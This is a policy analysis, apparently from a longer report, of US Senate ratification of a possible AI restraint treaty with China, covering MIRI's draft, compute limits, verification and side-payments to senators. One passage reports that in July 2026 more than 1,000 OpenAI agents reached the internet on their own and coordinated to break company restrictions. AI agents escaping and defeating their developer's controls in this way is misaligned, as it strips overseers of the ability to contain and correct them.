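The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have a direct interest in either treaty. A narrow one would need a definition of human control that the armed forces could apply to missile defenses and drones, which must act within seconds. Trump and Xi's oral understanding in Shenzhen left the difficult terms undefined, though it suggests that the administration accepts the principle. The chiefs would probably prefer a definition that covered few existing weapons.

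MIRI's draft would affect military planning more. Its summary lists no exemption for military computing, and the armed forces would lose the chance to buy more capable general-purpose models, but they would benefit if China lost it too. Whether the chiefs thought this trade worthwhile would depend on how confident they were of detecting a secret Chinese program. Senators who could not judge the intelligence themselves would look to the chiefs, as they did in 1963.

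Public opinion favors restraint in general. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Gallup found that 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area, and in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers.

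These results make it safer for a senator to vote for controls, but they do not measure support for a treaty with China. People oppose data centers for many reasons, and a voter who fears AI may fear Chinese AI more. The test ban treaty was also popular in 1999, and the Senate still rejected it. The data center votes may impress senators more than the polls, because they show that people will vote on the subject.

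### How fast the Senate would have to move

The nine arms control votes between 1963 and 2010 came two to 51 months after signing, with a median of nine months. At the median pace, a treaty signed in July 2027 would come to a vote in April 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. The longest wait, 51 months for the Chemical Weapons Convention, was longer than the time from the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to the companies' appeals four years later.

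A delay that hardly mattered for missiles could undermine limits on AI, because companies in both countries would have a reason to finish training runs above the treaty's threshold before it took effect. Governments must not defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed, but that duty would give Trump no clear power to stop an American company in the meantime. The signatories could reduce the problem by agreeing on a voluntary pause until the Senate voted, if the companies cooperated. MIRI's draft addresses the related danger of outdated limits by letting its technical body change the thresholds. Emergency changes could last up to 30 days without the two governments' approval. The Senate would have to accept in advance that the obligations could change after its vote.

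The Senate can act quickly when enough members want it to. It approved the 1963 test ban in seven weeks. An accident could create that level of support, and MIRI names an alarming crisis or near miss as one thing that might prompt governments to act. The public already had one serious warning in July 2026, when it learned that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had reached the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The news helped produce bills, letters and a voluntary accord, but by early December Congress had not passed a law in response. A worse accident might win over the Republicans whose votes are still needed, but a Chinese attack on Taiwan could turn them against the treaty before the Senate had finished its hearings.

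## What senators could demand in return

By early December 2026, no Republican senator appeared to have said what they would want in return for supporting an AI restraint treaty. Any list of their demands is therefore partly guesswork based on earlier treaties. The labels below distinguish the guesses from what members of Congress have asked for.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asked of a treaty | A senator wanted it in an agreement with China | Testing standards, human control, technical verification, a pause |
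| Sought separately | Members of Congress wanted it, but not in exchange for a treaty vote | Chip export controls, military AI, lower electricity bills |
| Inferred | Senators obtained something similar for an earlier treaty, or the new terms would give them reason to ask | Annual certification, readiness to resume, compensation |

Only Democrats and Sanders made demands of the first kind. Most of those demands come from the September letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published. Sanders separately urged Trump to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

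### Assurances about the text

Senators would want to know what the treaty banned and whether the United States could catch a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft, which shows how far treaty language could satisfy them.

| Assurance | Label | What MIRI's draft provides | Would China have to agree to a change? |
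|---|---|---|---|
| A workable definition | Inferred | Limits counted in training operations | Yes, to change the limits |
| Detection in time | Verification asked of a treaty, an intelligence judgment inferred | Inspectors, intelligence and challenge inspections | Yes, to change inspection rights |
| Protection of trade secrets | Inferred | Supervised access to code and data | Yes |
| Annual certification | Inferred | None | No |
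| An expiry date and a quick exit | Inferred | Unlimited duration and 12 months' notice | Yes |

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore treats any unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. The Senate could exclude such software by attaching an understanding.

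A fixed limit on training operations would soon become outdated, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The draft includes a research ban and adjustable limits because of this trend.

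It also lets the American and Chinese members of its governing council amend the main text if both agree. The Senate insisted on voting on any amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it would probably insist on the same for this agreement. That condition would bind only the American member, so China would not have to accept it.

Even supporters of strict rules might find the limit too low. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause in Sanders's bill would apply above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit.

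### Could the United States detect a violation in time?

Before voting, senators could ask the intelligence agencies how large a violation would have to be for them to notice it, and how soon they would. The table combines Scher and colleagues' views on finding hidden chips with the time those chips would need. It uses their assumption that an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is at lower numerical precision than in the earlier estimates for a 16-chip cluster.

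| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 4 months |

China could break the computing limit within two weeks using 1,000 hidden chips. By Nitze's standard, such a small violation would hardly matter, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has already released a model, V3, that took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. A training run a thousand times the limit might matter, but it would take about three years on 10,000 hidden chips, which should give American intelligence agencies time to find them. Faster chips and better training methods would shorten that time, so the agencies would have to repeat their assessment regularly.

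The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to hold a challenge inspection, but the council must make that decision unanimously, so China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Senators might at first prefer that rule, but it would also let China inspect a suspected American site over American objections.

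### Company secrets

Inspectors at chemical plants mostly needed to see equipment and take samples. Under MIRI's draft, a company planning a monitored training run would have to show all its code and data to the technical body's staff. The company could supervise the staff and log what they read, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

These rules would make it harder for an inspector to steal a company's methods. But the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, and it may request copies of partly trained models. Under another article, no country will gain access to models it did not train unless their owner agrees, so the negotiators would have to settle which rule prevails. Under the current text, an American company could reasonably fear that the Chinese government would obtain its methods.

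American officials could instead review the code, and devices on the chips would report only whether a run stayed within the limits. Scher and colleagues expect that devices that can resist covert tampering by a government would take two to five more years to develop. A senator could accept foreign inspectors until then or insist on waiting for the devices.

For military and intelligence data centers, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This would help win support from the Armed Services Committee. However, China would have the same right and could describe many of its own data centers as sensitive.

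### Certification, expiry and exit

The Senate could require the president to certify each year that China and American companies were complying. This would be the easiest assurance to give, because it needs only the president. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, suggests a standard for judging the companies. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The White House accord would fail that test, since its signers only "believe" that companies "should" adopt controls.

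If the president could not certify compliance, the Senate might require a report and a plan to fix the problem. Automatic withdrawal would be riskier, because a single disputed incident could end the treaty.

The draft's exit terms would be much harder to get through the Senate. During the 12-month notice period, a departing country would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, to places the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. The United States could leave only by giving up much of its AI industry. MIRI wants this because it thinks a country that left and raced ahead could endanger everyone, but a senator afraid of being trapped in the treaty would be unlikely to accept it.

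Without that requirement, though, either country could give six months' notice, keep all its chips, and start a huge training run on the day the notice expired. A five-year term might be a workable compromise if the treaty limited how many chips each country could add during the term. The draft already lets its council limit chip production for this reason.

### Why money for AI differs from money for warheads

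New START limited the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads, however much Congress spent on a new uranium plant. The modernization money changed the condition of the weapons without raising that limit.

A cap on the computing power used in training has no such protection, because better methods get more ability out of the same amount. Suppose Congress won votes for ratification by funding research into those methods, and the computing needed for a given ability then fell fourfold a year (an invented rate) instead of threefold. After three years, a training run at the limit would match one that used 64 times as much computing with the original methods, instead of 27 times.

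In the table below, a concession is compatible if it does not make general-purpose AI more capable or help a country catch up quickly after leaving the treaty. A self-defeating concession would increase the capability the treaty restrains. A concession is doubtful if its compatibility depends on details, or if it puts China's signature or Democratic votes at risk. The reactions attributed to China are inferences.

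| Side-payment | Label | China's likely reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider military use of existing AI | Sought separately | Matching it | Compatible |
| A military exemption from the training limits | Inferred | Accepting it for itself too | Self-defeating |
| Research into more efficient training or better chips | Inferred | Matching it | Self-defeating |
| Chips and research teams kept ready to resume | Inferred | Suspecting a plan to leave | Doubtful |
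| Money for monitoring | Inferred, though senators asked for verification | Accepting it if the tools are shared | Compatible |
| Tighter chip controls on China | Sought separately | Strong objection | Doubtful |
| Compensation for companies | Inferred | Little concern | Compatible |
| Liability relief for companies | Inferred | Little concern | Doubtful |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Sought separately | Little concern | Doubtful |
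| Cheaper electricity and a better grid | Sought separately | Little concern | Compatible |
| Large new data centers | Inferred | Suspicion | Doubtful |
| Worker protections | Sought separately | Little concern | Compatible |

There seems to be no published estimate of what any of these would cost as part of an AI treaty.

### Military programs and readiness

More military spending has the longest record as a side-payment, from Trident in 1972 to Nunn's budget increases in 1979. Senators of both parties already want more military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

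The same text would require human judgment over the use of force and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republicans accepted it. A president could therefore offer money for drones or logistics systems that use existing models, tied to rules both parties have backed. That spending would not weaken limits on new general-purpose models.

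A military exemption from the training limits might be easy to negotiate, because China would want one too. But either government could then train banned models in military laboratories. Lighter inspection of military sites would meet part of the same demand while keeping the limits.

Some senators would probably ask that the US stay ready to resume the restricted AI work, as the Joint Chiefs asked for nuclear testing in 1963. The hardware might not cost much. At 2025 prices, a reserve of 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $310 million, not counting buildings and power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. If they earned an average of $500,000 a year, a figure made up for illustration, keeping 1,000 of them on call would cost $500 million a year.

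It is harder to say what those researchers would do while they waited. Underground tests kept the weapons laboratories in practice after 1963, but MIRI's draft bans the research on better training methods that could keep AI researchers in practice. The draft cites an opposite precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work from 1994. Paying AI researchers to work on verification or medicine would follow that example and comply with the treaty, but it would not fully satisfy a senator who wanted them ready for an AI race.

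### Monitoring and chip controls

Money for monitoring would appeal both to senators who want a treaty and to those who doubt that the United States could verify one. The 1963 safeguards and Clinton's in 1995 both included better detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives some idea of the scale, with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 sensors at nuclear sites. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at 500 data centers would take 1,000 inspectors. If each cost $200,000 a year, the bill would be $200 million. (The number of data centers and the cost of an inspector are invented.)

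China would probably accept monitoring tools that both countries had designed and tested. The draft also permits devices that could switch off chips remotely, which both China and the Pentagon might refuse.

Chip controls are the concession most popular with hawks in both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to tighten them in the year-end defense bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists them among the AI measures most likely to pass. The Senate's 1997 condition on chemical exports is a partial precedent for such a demand.

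Tighter controls on China would not raise AI capability, but they could prevent a treaty. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power", Common Dreams reported. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so new restrictions on China would contradict the treaty. Each sale of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the council's unanimous approval.

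Congress could aim new controls at smuggling and at countries outside the treaty, as the draft does. It could also keep existing controls on China until the president had certified China's compliance for a year or two. China would dislike the delay, but the prospect of ending those controls would give it a reason to comply.

### Payments to companies

Companies would ask for compensation if the treaty stopped them from using expensive chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Congress could gather chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public use, for which the Constitution requires payment. Their draft lets owners keep the chips and use them to run existing models, which would reduce the compensation owed. Congress could pay for chips that owners must move or switch off without conflicting with the treaty. Compensating companies for lost profits would cost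 far more, and they might spend the money on research into more efficient training unless Congress also banned that research.

Liability relief would protect companies from some lawsuits. None of the arms control votes since 1963 offers a close precedent, and many Democrats are moving toward greater liability. National Law Review describes a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would let people sue developers when AI systems cause certain harms. Broad relief would also weaken a company's reasons to be careful. A narrow law could limit protection to cases where obeying the treaty forced a company to break a contract.

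Federal preemption, under which a national law overrides state laws, would be worth more to the companies. In 2025, supporters tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, now in line to chair the Commerce Committee, halted the effort. Democrats generally want national rules to set a minimum that states may exceed. Preemption would not change the treaty's limits, but a president who offered it to win two Republicans might lose far more Democrats. A clause that overrode only state laws obstructing treaty inspections would be safer.

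### Electricity, data centers and workers

The uranium plant planned for Tennessee, whose two Republican senators voted for New START, is the best precedent for spending in particular states. Electricity could play a similar role for AI. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on AI's electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

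On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill sponsored by Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centers. Democrats held 47 seats before the election, so at least two dozen Republicans must have voted for it. The vote shows that many Republicans care about these issues, but if the bill becomes law on its own, a president will have less to offer senators in return for supporting an AI agreement.

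Spending on the grid would help households and factories whether or not the treaty lasted. Large new data centers would be a worse concession, because they would add computing power that a country could use to train AI after leaving the treaty, and because many voters do not want them nearby. Landes attributes the local votes against data centers mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

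Worker protections have no clear arms control precedent either. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for them, so offering them would do more to keep Democrats united than to win over Republicans. Retraining people who lose jobs to AI would not change the treaty's limits.

### An illustrative package for 11 Republicans

Everything in this example is invented, including the treaty, the groups of senators and the sums. Suppose Trump signs a five-year treaty with China that requires testing and inspection and caps the size of training runs a little above today's largest. It is stricter than the narrow treaty the 17 Democrats described and much looser than MIRI's. If all 56 Democrats support it, it needs 11 Republican votes.

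| Group | Votes | What the group receives | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans already open to AI rules | 3 | An understanding that exempts ordinary software, and a law requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms | None |
| Republicans concerned mainly with defense | 4 | An intelligence judgment, annual certification, and money for monitoring and military use of existing AI | $12 billion |
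| Republicans worried about electricity bills | 3 | Grid improvements and protection for customers | $4 billion |
| A Republican concerned mainly with business | 1 | Protection of trade secrets, and compensation for chips switched off | $2 billion |
| Democrats | 56 | Retraining and other help for workers | $2 billion |

The package costs $20 billion. It leaves out preemption, liability relief and a military exemption, each of which would lose Democratic votes or weaken the treaty. The military money comes with the Armed Services Committee's rules on human judgment, which should make the money easier for doves to accept. Existing chip controls on China stay in place for now, a position Schumer could defend.

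The package has no votes to spare, so if the military money drove away two Democrats, it would have to attract two more Republicans. The groups may also split. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" on AI even within their own parties.

China would have to accept the cap, the inspection rules and the five-year term, so Trump would need to learn what senators wanted on those points before he signed. He could settle the payments with Congress afterwards. National Law Review points out that AI measures can be included in the annual defense and spending bills, which Congress has to pass. Some of the money could then arrive before the Senate voted on the treaty. The military programs could also expire with the treaty, unlike those promised for New START, which outlasted it.

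### No weapons laboratories to pay

A skeptic could object that the old bargains worked because the government had weapons laboratories to pay. The laboratories depended on federal money, senators took their directors' opinions seriously, and the treaties still left them work to do. But private companies build most advanced AI, and they can raise more from investors than Congress is likely to offer. They most want to train better models, which an AI treaty would restrict.

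Congress could supply part of what is missing by creating a public verification laboratory. The monitoring devices that MIRI's draft relies on do not yet exist in a secure form, so the laboratory would have years of work. It could hire some of the researchers the treaty left idle, and senators would compete to have it in their states. Its scientists would have no company's profits to protect, so they could give the Senate independent advice on whether the treaty was working. Cantwell has already proposed safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, according to National Law Review. Sanders's bill would go further and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

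This reply works better for a treaty that comes to a vote in several years than for one in 2027. Los Alamos was 20 years old when the Senate approved the first test ban. A new laboratory would have little reputation and few employees to lobby for it, so senators would still turn to company scientists for technical advice. Paying a laboratory also doesn't guarantee its support, as the weapons laboratory directors showed in their 1999 testimony on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.
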